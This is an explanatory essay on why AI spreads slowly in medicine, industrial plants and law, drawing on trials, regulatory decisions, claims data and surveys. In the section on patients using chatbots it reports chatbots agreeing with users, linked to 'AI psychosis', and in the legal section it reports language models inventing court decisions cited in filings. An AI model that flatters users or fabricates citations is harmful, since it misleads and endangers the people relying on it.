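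The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has spread slowly in medicine because using it there can be dangerous. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes software for patient records, had found the program accurate in its own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted in the tests were ones doctors had already spotted.

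Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety concerns limit how fast AI can spread wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and that regulation often just enforces this limit. They expect slow adoption to remain normal in such work, though they think it plausible that some rules are too burdensome. If they are right, removing the rules would leave careful hospitals about as slow as before and let careless ones harm patients. If the rules are needless, removing them should speed up adoption without causing more harm.

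### One eye test on its way to routine use

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, analyses photographs of the retina and decides whether a patient needs to see a specialist. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to do this without a doctor reading the image. It was the first AI in any medical specialty to receive such authorisation, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

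The FDA based its decision on a trial with 900 patients. The program detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, the program would detect 87 of them, miss 13 and unnecessarily send 84 of the other 900 to a specialist.

Few AI medical devices need a new randomised trial to get FDA clearance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared by 2023. About 97% took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only six devices had a reported randomised trial. Clearance delays products, but hundreds have still obtained it.

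After clearance, a hospital still needs to know whether the tool works with its own patients and cameras. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven AI programs on images from US veterans. The share of disease each program detected ranged from 51% to 86%. In Thailand, another program rejected between 8% and 39% of images as too low in quality. A hospital would have good reason to run these checks even without a law.

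American clinics bill insurers by code, and the code for AI reading of retinal photographs took effect in January 2021, almost three years after the FDA's decision. Unless staff can also order the test and see its result in the patient record, they have to copy data between two programs. Aeye Health, a competitor, has built its test into Epic's record system. According to a company press release reported in Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR*, a clinic can now get a result in Epic in less than a minute.

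With most diagnostic AI, a doctor signs off on the final result. LumineticsCore does not need this approval, because no doctor has to interpret the photograph and the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

By 2021, the law allowed the test, insurers had a code for it and no doctor had to vouch for the reading, but hardly anyone used it. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) reports that only 0.09% of nearly five million diabetes patients at 62 American healthcare organisations had an AI reading between 2021 and 2023. The rate barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in the first year to 58.6 in the last. Over the same period, the use of remote readings by people nearly tripled, so clinics did want photographs of the retina.

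The data may miss some patients, and they end before the latest integration with record systems. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the tool, but each could be using it on very few patients. Still, the flat rate after 2021 is strong evidence that rules were not the only obstacle. The researchers cite cost, lack of awareness and the work of fitting the test into a clinic's routine, as well as one remaining regulatory hurdle, FDA approval of the software for imaging devices.

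### England and Scotland

England's national screening programme photographs the eyes of about 2.2 million people with diabetes a year. Up to three trained people grade each set of pictures. The programme does not use AI for this because the UK National Screening Committee has not recommended it. The committee found the evidence insufficient in 2021 and reopened the question in 2024. According to the committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a newer review concluded that some AI programs are as good as the first human grader and that the health service could test them in practice. The committee was still collecting comments on that review in August 2026.

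Scotland introduced automated grading in 2011. The disease and the public health service are similar in both places, and the same products are available, so the fifteen-year difference must come largely from how the two programmes make decisions.

England has some reason to be cautious. Retinal Physician reports a test of eight programs on about 200,000 English screening visits. All eight detected the most dangerous form of the disease about as well as human graders or better. But they wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy patients, depending on the program. The best program would spare human graders 77% of their cases, and the worst only 26%. Choosing a poor program would therefore waste money more than endanger patients, and the committee could deal with that by approving particular products.

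One decision in England could change how graders handle 2.2 million screenings a year. In the United States, thousands of clinics each make their own decision, and each has to buy a camera, train staff and collect payment. Approval can therefore be the main obstacle to a product in a centralised system but a minor obstacle to the same product in a fragmented one.

British rules may soon change more broadly. In October 2026 the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

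### How much AI American patients get

The FDA's list of AI devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Insurance claims are a closer measure of use than this figure, which counts the devices companies may sell.

*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers the claims of 16 million privately insured American adults from 2018 to 2023. Insurers paid for AI software in the care of 8,272 of them, or about one in 1,900. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, but three quarters of the total came from one type of product, which estimates from a heart scan how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow.

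Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, often refuses to pay for AI services in radiology. Radiologists billed it for 83,392 of these services from 2018 to 2023, and it paid for 47%, according to Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. In 2023 it paid for 32%. The claims data do not show why Medicare refused the other claims. The annual number of services billed still rose about 36-fold over the period, so unreliable payment may have slowed growth but did not prevent it.

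Billing claims miss a lot of AI because hospitals can't bill separately for software inside a scanner or a program that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, a review article, says that more than 90% of American health systems use AI for reading images, but this figure counts every system that uses it, however little. The article describes adoption outside imaging as slow and says health systems consistently blame the lack of direct payment.

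AI use among doctors doubled in an American Medical Association survey, according to Radiology Business' *AI use doubles among docs* (2026). Doctors have taken up AI much faster for writing notes than for prescribing. Few prescribers in the task survey by Bick and colleagues used it for prescribing.

The FDA had not authorised any device that uses a language model by September 2026, so American doctors who consult one about a diagnosis are using a product that no regulator has tested for the purpose. In a discussion paper, the FDA considers assessing such devices partly by their competence, drawing on how medical schools and hospitals train and examine doctors. A language model can answer questions on almost any condition, so a trial of one disease, like the one for LumineticsCore, would cover very little of what it does.

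### Trials and what followed them

Of the 1,357 AI medical devices cleared by December 2025, only three had a study of patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. If good evidence led to adoption, the few tools with strong trials should be in wide use.

The Swedish MASAI trial is the clearest success. Researchers randomly assigned 106,000 women to either standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each image a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with no increase in false alarms, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

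Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which tend to be more aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is no worse than the old one. The result supports using AI to save radiologists' time, but it is weaker evidence that AI saves lives.

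Many Swedish regions have started to use the method. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says this takes little more than connecting the software to existing IT systems. England responded to the same evidence with another trial, which will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

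The other large trial tested a language model at Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers with a three-year diploma see most patients there on their own. AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit and shows green if all is well, yellow for a small problem and red for a critical one. An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

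Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better with the tool. They randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers and compared outcomes for about 9,300 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with AI.

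The trial was too small to detect a meaningful difference. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that doing so would take about 139,000 people, because treatment rarely fails in primary care (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

Clinicians also often didn't fully follow good advice. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 72% of cases. A rule that leaves the final decision to a person protects patients from the AI's mistakes, but here it probably also reduced the benefit they got from its advice.

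Penda was using AI Consult before anyone knew whether it improved patients' health, and Mateen is working to spread it to other countries although the trial did not show a health benefit. That may be reasonable, since the tool costs four cents per patient and there was no sign of harm. In the United States, AI eye tests have remained rare despite a randomised trial, described in Retinal Physician, in which all the young people with diabetes who were offered an AI test on the spot completed their eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. Strong evidence has helped in Sweden, but its effect on use elsewhere is hard to see.

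### What a doctor risks

An American patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard of care is what a reasonably careful doctor in the same field would have done. AI advice can match that standard or depart from it, and the doctor can follow the advice or not.

| AI's advice | If the doctor follows it | If the doctor ignores it |
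|---|---|---|
| Agrees with accepted practice | Low risk, even if the patient does badly | High risk if the patient comes to harm |
| Departs from accepted practice | High risk if the patient comes to harm | Low risk, even if the AI was right |

Suppose the usual drug for a condition helps 70 of 100 patients, and an AI recommends an unusual one that would help 80. A doctor who prescribes the usual drug will have 30 patients it doesn't help, but can defend each prescription as accepted practice. Following the AI would reduce that number to 20, but each of those patients could argue that the doctor gambled on a computer's suggestion. The law thus gives doctors a reason to use AI to catch mistakes, but also to ignore it when it improves on accepted practice.

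Ignoring a correct warning also exposes the doctor to legal risk, because software can record the warning and the doctor's response. If an American hospital kept a log of red alerts like Penda's, a lawyer suing on a patient's behalf would check it first. Some doctors may therefore prefer not to have the tool.

The standard of care can change as medical practice changes. Reality Is Malleable's *The Burden of Better*, a personal essay, argues that once AI reliably catches what doctors miss, working without it may come to look negligent. Liability could therefore slow a tool's adoption for years, then push hospitals towards it once enough doctors use it.

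Manufacturers can shorten the wait by accepting liability themselves, as the maker of LumineticsCore did. A company can do this more easily for one narrow test with a known error rate than for a language model that comments on every kind of illness.

### Utah changes the rules

In October 2026 an AI from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments in Utah without a doctor's visit. Nolla says this is a first in the United States, although Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The service starts at $4.99 a month.

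The doctors' supervision loosens in stages, as described by Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) and the state's licensing division agreed to relax certain state rules on who may provide care, for twelve months and only for the service Nolla had proposed. Federal law still applies, and Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla accepted these terms, which suggests that licensing was a bigger obstacle than liability for a service covering a mild condition and a short list of drugs.

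The pilot allowed the AI to prescribe without making it more capable, so this is an unusually clean change in one factor. It is weak evidence by itself, because a ban on AI prescribing obviously prevents AI prescribing. The number of people who use the service once they can will be more informative. If few do, the service will resemble the eye test, which stayed rare after its legal obstacles were removed.

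The stages also show how much a regulator can learn from a few hundred patients. If the AI makes no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule. After 500 cases without one, the limit is about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, where most mistakes mean a rash or a wasted month. For a drug that can kill, a regulator would want doctors to review many thousands of cases. Rules can loosen quickly here partly because mistakes usually do little harm, so the third explanation is hard to separate from the second.

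### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients can start using AI at home within minutes, while hospitals put the same technology through years of trials and committees. Patients need no licence, clearance or payment code to describe their symptoms to ChatGPT or paste in a scan report. Radiology Business' *AI-generated reports cut read times* (2025) includes an item on chatbots that explain MRI findings. OpenAI offered the public the same GPT-4o model that Penda's clinicians used.

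This supports the view that rules slow hospitals down, since the model is equally capable whether a patient or a hospital uses it. But patients also differ from hospitals in other ways. They pay little or nothing for an answer, don't need to connect the model to a record system, and are themselves harmed if it makes a mistake. A chatbot also cannot order a blood test or write a prescription, so the law still controls what happens after the conversation.

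The use of chatbots without a gatekeeper has also caused harm that nobody tested for. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mention "AI psychosis", which they link to chatbots' tendency to agree with the user. They say such effects surprised most observers. This is some evidence that the danger medical rules are meant to prevent is real. Anyone judging whether the rules do more good than harm would also have to count the people who saw a doctor in time because of a chatbot.

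## Missing data and long-lived equipment in manufacturing and energy

Connecting AI to existing systems is harder in factories and power plants than in clinics. An American clinic can use an AI eye test before it is connected to patient records if staff are willing to copy the results by hand. In factories and power plants, much of the information AI would need comes from machines, many of which predate the internet.

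According to the fourth explanation, industrial firms adopt AI slowly because it needs digitised records, connected equipment and reorganised work. When ChatGPT came out, a marketing department already had its texts on a computer, and an employee could paste one into a browser. A steelworks may first have to fit sensors, connect incompatible systems and change what its operators do.

Factories took decades to adopt electricity for similar reasons. At first, owners used a large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. Much of the benefit came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

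If this explanation is right, better models should achieve little by themselves in plants that lack sensors and data.

### Three uses of AI in one factory

Surveys often merge three uses of AI that need very different things from a plant.

| Use | Example | What it needs | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for inspection, maintenance and forecasting | Finding scratches on car doors with a camera | Cameras or sensors, and many past examples | Let a faulty part through or stop the line for nothing |
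| Language models in the office | Summarising a supplier's contract | Almost nothing from the machines | Waste time or mislead a buyer |
| AI control of physical processes | Setting the temperature of a furnace | Live data and a way to send commands | Ruin a batch, damage equipment or injure people |

Some industrial plants used machine learning long before ChatGPT, but most did not. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of US manufacturing plants used AI of any kind in 2021.

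Language models have since become the most common kind of AI in business generally. According to the Office for National Statistics, 18% of British firms with at least ten employees used them in June 2026, while 12% used machine learning to process data, 6% used it to process images and 2% used AI in robotics. Some firms used more than one of these.

### How many industrial firms use AI

Manufacturers in the United States expected their AI adoption rate of about 12% to rise by five or six percentage points within six months, one of the largest expected increases Goldschlag found in any sector.

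Among European Union firms with at least ten employees, 17.3% of manufacturers and 10.8% of construction firms used AI, according to official figures in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). Inzonex dates these figures to 2024, when the average for all sectors was 13.5%, but they may come from the 2025 survey, when the average was 20.0%. Manufacturers were therefore a little above or below the average, depending on the year.

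Chinese figures are higher but hard to compare. An industry ministry official said in July 2026 that AI had reached more than 30% of major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The market research company IDC found that the share of industrial firms using large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution*. The later figure is lower, so the two figures must cover different firms or different uses. Neither includes the small workshops that lower the American rate.

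Industrial firms in Europe, China and Britain use AI less in production than elsewhere in the business. Among European manufacturers that use AI, 30.4% use it for marketing and sales and 27.1% for administration, according to Inzonex. In China, production's share of AI applications rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025. Sinolytics' *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications* notes that this was still well below the share in research and marketing. British manufacturers most often get their AI from free software, which suggests they use chatbots more than systems that control equipment such as furnaces.

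Allen found that generative AI use grew faster among American manufacturing workers than in four other large industries, but the growth was measured from an unusually low point. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that 35.2% of manufacturing workers used it in the third quarter of 2024, 25.0% in the fourth and 39.9% a year after that. From third quarter to third quarter, the increase was only six points. Much of the fourth-quarter drop is probably sampling error, because each round of the survey reaches roughly 300 manufacturing workers and a figure can easily be five points off.

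By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 47.7%, slightly above the 45% for all workers. A chatbot needs no sensors, so these workers could start using AI without waiting for their factory's equipment to change.

### An AI adviser for a refinery furnace

Suppose a refinery wants AI to advise its operators on a furnace that heats crude oil. A lower temperature saves fuel, but too low a temperature leaves valuable products in the residue.

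A team applying AI to a furnace first needs the furnace's past readings. These are stored in a database called a historian, which often keeps a reading only when it differs enough from the last one, so small fluctuations that might warn of a fault are missing. Laboratory results are in another system, and the operators' reasons for past changes may exist only in handwritten notes. Someone also has to work out that the label "TI-4012" refers to the thermometer at the furnace outlet, and that it read three degrees too high until a technician replaced it.

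A refinery may not have access to all the data its equipment produces. The manufacturer of a large compressor, for example, may monitor it under a service contract and keep the detailed readings in a proprietary format, which also makes it harder for the refinery to switch to another service provider. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, but this doesn't help with old compressors that record nothing.

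Plants usually separate the network that controls equipment from the office network and the internet, so that someone who steals an email password cannot open a valve. Some use a device that physically lets data travel only out of the control network. AI that only gives advice can work from a copy of the data outside that network, but AI that sets the temperature itself needs a path back in, which the separation is meant to block.

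An independent safety system shuts the furnace down if the pressure or temperature passes a limit. Refineries generally design such systems to the standard IEC 61511, which requires them to show how reliably each safety function will work. AI that only advises operators can stay outside the safety system, though engineers still have to consider what happens if operators follow bad advice. If AI became part of the safety system, the refinery would have to show how often the AI fails, and probably show it again after each retraining.

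Finally, technicians can fit a new sensor inside the furnace only when it is cold. Refineries shut down their main units for overhaul every few years, and an extra shutdown means losing a great deal of production. The furnace may stay in use for decades. So may the transformers in a power grid, where a similar project would go through many of the same steps.

The table gives invented durations in months.

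| Step | With today's model | With a much better model |
|---|---|---|
| Match and clean the data | 8 | 2 |
| Agree access with equipment makers | 4 | 4 |
| Connect the networks safely | 3 | 3 |
| Build the adviser | 5 | 1 |
| Review safety | 4 | 3 |
| Wait for a shutdown to fit sensors | 24 | 24 |
| Try it out alongside the operators | 6 | 6 |
| Total, one step after another | 54 | 43 |

Better models help most with reading old manuals, matching names and translating formats. They shorten this project by 11 months, or about a fifth. But a sensible team would do the other preparation while it waited for the shutdown. The better model would then save no time, because the project would take 30 months with either one.

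If the furnace already had all the sensors it needed, the project would take 30 months with today's model and 19 with the better one. A good enough model might also remove the need to wait by estimating a missing reading from the other instruments, as engineers already do for some measurements. A more capable model can therefore partly make up for missing equipment, and vice versa.

### Productivity fell before it rose

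The best evidence on what happens after a factory adopts AI comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* by McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025). They worked with the Census Bureau on a mandatory survey of manufacturing plants for 2021, which asked managers about AI in six functions, from quality control to sales forecasting, and about specific technologies such as machine vision. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, then tracked firm growth up to 2021.

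They combined the answers into an index of AI use and compared plants one standard deviation apart, a sizeable but not extreme difference. After they adjusted for size, equipment, management and many other factors, the plants with more AI produced 1.33% less from the same inputs in 2021. Comparing the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of about 2%.

In a third estimate, the same increase in AI use cut productivity by far more, about 44%. Adopters may differ from other plants in ways that no survey records, so McElheran and colleagues based this estimate on managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise had held them back. Plants without this problem used more AI, and the researchers argue that the answer otherwise has little to do with how well a plant runs.

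That figure covers only plants that adopted AI just because they happened to have the skills, about 3% of the sample, so it can't be taken as typical. These plants were 60% less likely than average to be highly digitised, which probably made their losses worse and gives some support to the data explanation. The method also depends on an assumption that can't be fully tested, although the researchers' checks were consistent with it.

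The losses seem to come from disrupted work. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. The losses were greatest in plants at least 25 years old. Many of these plants gave up practices that had helped them, such as making sure workers knew the production targets and reviewing performance figures with them. McElheran and colleagues estimate that giving up these practices explains about half of the older plants' loss.

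Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in the data in 2021 grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. Younger firms gained the most. Early losses were smaller at firms that pursued new products and markets, and at plants that produced a few products continuously.

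The gains are somewhat overstated because the comparison excludes firms that adopted AI and then closed. The data also don't show when each firm adopted AI, so the recovery time is unknown. Yu and colleagues found a similar dip and recovery in the profit margins of large American companies, but no difference in revenue per employee.

All the factory data also predate ChatGPT. The early loss may be smaller for language models, because giving office staff a chatbot disrupts a plant much less than rebuilding a production line. For AI on the factory floor, the results give the owner of an old, profitable plant a good reason to wait, even if the technology works.

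### Plants with data and no AI

Many plants that have data still don't use AI. In the 2021 survey, 91% of plants had digitised at least some of their information, roughly four times the share that used AI. Nearly 65% used predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast from past data. In the euro area, 13.4% of manufacturing, energy, water and waste firms analysed data in 2025 but neither used AI nor bought the more advanced cloud services, according to DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity*.

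A plant that keeps its sales on a spreadsheet and its maintenance records on paper would still meet the standard of "at least some". The age of the systems also matters. American plants with cloud computing used more AI, but plants with more computing equipment on site did not.

In the survey, 43% of plant managers said cost had prevented or delayed AI adoption, 28% cited trouble finding a use for it and 12% cited a lack of expertise. Only about 1% cited uncertainty about regulations or industry standards. The cost may include sensors and data work, so missing data could still be a reason for slow adoption. The answers suggest that safety certification didn't stop most plants, perhaps because few had got far enough to need it.

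In more recent surveys covering all sectors, businesses also cite a lack of skills and knowledge. Lack of skills is the barrier EU businesses cite most, at 70.3%, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). American firms with no plans to use AI cite not knowing what it can do more often than cost or technical readiness, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

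The cost of an accident may explain slow adoption as much as missing data. Suppose AI control of the refinery furnace would save $1 million of fuel a year, and an explosion would cost $1 billion. The AI is worth using only if it adds less than one explosion per thousand years of operation. By the usual statistical rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 3,000 furnace-years without an explosion. Perfect records of past temperatures would do little to reduce that number. A reliable shutdown system would help more, because it catches the AI's errors before they do harm.

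Mining companies in Western Australia dealt with the same problem by keeping people away from their driverless haul trucks, which have run on private roads since 2008. The early trucks, however, relied more on satellite positioning and fixed rules than on machine learning.

But the risk of accidents can't be the whole explanation either. More than three quarters of plants in the 2021 survey used no AI at all, even for tasks like sales forecasting, where a mistake doesn't cause an accident. Of the three requirements in the fourth explanation, the need to reorganise work has the best evidence, because productivity fell even in plants that had the data and equipment to start.

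### What the fast adopters had

In the American survey, plants that used more AI tended to be large and to have predictive analytics, cloud computing and close monitoring of production. High productivity beforehand did not predict AI use. Workshops that made small custom orders had less to gain, because a product made only once provides little data for training an inspection camera.

The Chinese government reports much faster adoption in selected plants. In its "pioneer-level" smart factories, AI agents cover more than 70% of business scenarios, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. The government chose these factories as models for others, and a "scenario" could be anything from scheduling deliveries to running a machine, so the figure is weak evidence about adoption in ordinary plants.

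One such effort is appliance maker Midea's "intelligent agent factory". A company executive told Global Times that a central system directs its robots, injection-moulding machines, cameras and sensors together. Midea makes large numbers of similar products, which gives it plenty of repeated examples. It also owns the robot manufacturer KUKA, so it probably has less trouble getting data from its own robots than most factories.

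China is also trying to supply the missing data before AI arrives in its factories. By December 2025, 89.6% of its major industrial firms had made digital upgrades, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026). The industry ministry is promoting 5G parts that let old machines supply data, which costs less than replacing the machines. Its plan calls for 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 1,000 advanced industrial AI agents by 2027, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If missing data is the main obstacle, production's share of Chinese AI applications should rise quickly once factories can use those datasets.

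## Established firms and the billable hour in law

Law firms have had few of the data problems that hold factories back, because their contracts, emails and court filings were already on computers. If lawyers are slow to adopt AI, the reason may be how they earn money. The fifth explanation is that AI spreads slowly where the people who would have to adopt it profit from how they work now, and where new competitors can't easily take their customers.

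### Why an established firm might hold back

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer, because some of the new profit only replaces profit the monopolist already had. Economists call this the replacement effect.

*Power and Prediction* (2022), by the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, argues that the largest gains from AI come from redesigning a whole system rather than improving one task. A law firm can give its junior lawyers a drafting program and change nothing else. To make full use of the time saved, it would also have to change its prices, how it trains junior lawyers and how partners share profits. The partners who would have to agree to these changes have done well under the existing system.

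Both mechanisms are stronger where entry is restricted. In most American states only licensed lawyers may give legal advice or own a law firm, so a software company can't open one.

Suppose a law firm spends 100 hours on a matter. It bills $500 an hour, and each hour costs the firm $200. AI then cuts the work to 60 hours.

| | Hours | Client pays | Firm's cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, $500 an hour | 100 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
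| AI, $500 an hour | 60 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| AI, fixed fee | 60 | $50,000 | $12,000 | $38,000 |
| AI, $700 an hour | 60 | $42,000 | $12,000 | $30,000 |

The same program lowers the firm's profit by $12,000 under hourly billing and raises it by $8,000 under a fixed fee. In the compromise in the last row, the firm raises its hourly rate to keep its old profit, and the client still saves $8,000. This works only if clients compare total bills rather than hourly rates.

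The result also depends on what happens to the 40 hours that AI frees. If the firm sells them to another client at the usual rate, it earns another $12,000 in profit, which brings its total profit back to $30,000. If its lawyers sit idle on full salary, its costs stay at $20,000 and its profit falls to $10,000. A firm therefore has good reason to resist AI when it is short of work, but little reason when it is busy.

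Suppose a newcomer with the same costs offers to do the matter for $25,000, for a profit of $13,000. Matching that price would reduce the established firm's profit by $17,000, so the firm won't match it if the client has nowhere else to go. But once the client is ready to leave, the firm has to choose between earning $13,000 and earning nothing. Open entry can therefore overcome the replacement effect.

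### How much lawyers use AI

Lawyers are no longer slow to use AI for research and drafting. The State Bar of Texas's *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years earlier. Legal research was the most common use, which fits the high rate Bick and colleagues found for that task.

According to Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of attorneys at law firms use AI at least once a week. The share who use it three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47%. The main uses were research, correspondence, and drafting and summarising documents. Lawyers who are interested in AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, so these percentages could be too high, but that would not easily explain such a large increase.

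Larger firms have adopted AI more widely than smaller ones. The ABA Journal reports that in an autumn 2025 survey by 8am, a company that sells software to lawyers, 46% of all firms and 58% of firms with 20 or more lawyers had adopted general-purpose AI tools. Among individual legal professionals, 69% had adopted them, so many had started without their firm. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that among firms with at least 500 attorneys, all 40 that described their technology used AI tools made for lawyers.

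This counts against the simplest form of the fifth explanation, under which the largest firms should have been the last to buy such tools because they have the most hourly income to protect. The chief information officer of Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, one of the largest firms, told Bloomberg Law that its lawyers were eager and that the time went into vetting the tools and training people.

These figures are compatible with Garcia Luna's finding that businesses use AI less for legal and compliance work than for marketing. That finding covers businesses of every kind, and most small ones have no lawyer.

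AI has changed how lawyers work more than how firms run their business. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) describes widespread use but modest efficiency gains, and the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) finds high adoption while changes to operations and business are still developing. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would predict this, though firms may also just need more time.

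The people who would have to approve a redesign also tend to use AI less. Chatterji and colleagues found that, across all industries, executives, founders and partners sent fewer messages to ChatGPT than other users at the same organisation. Early-career workers sent about eight or nine more messages a week than the average user.

Clients may not know that AI did part of the work. In Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice*, four in ten respondents at law firms said their firm never discloses AI use on bills. Not disclosing AI use doesn't mean a firm overcharges. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge only for time they actually spent.

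### Invented citations and confidential data

Lawyers also have reasons for caution besides fees. Language models sometimes make things up, including court decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since found 2,334 cases worldwide that involve hallucinated material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Large firms make these mistakes too. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologised to a bankruptcy judge for documents full of errors.

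The penalties can end a career, although usually not for fake citations alone. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney for dishonesty about four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the attorney had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in court judgments.

Charlotin's count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged 117 for the fourth. He may still find more cases from recent quarters, but he largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem. In a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues found that even research tools that look up real documents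 before answering hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, though they tested an older generation of tools.

Other mistakes are harder to find. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes concede a point that the client did not need to give up, or rely on a decision that a court has set aside. Free software can check whether a case exists by comparing its citation with a collection of more than 18 million, but only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can tell whether a concession was a mistake. AI should therefore spread faster in legal research than in deciding what to argue, according to the cost rule from customer support.

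Sanctions have not stopped most lawyers from using AI, since use in Texas doubled while the number of cases grew, but they may still deter the rest. Of the Texas attorneys who choose not to use AI, 59% gave ethical concerns as a reason. A lawyer worried about fees might give the same answer because it sounds better.

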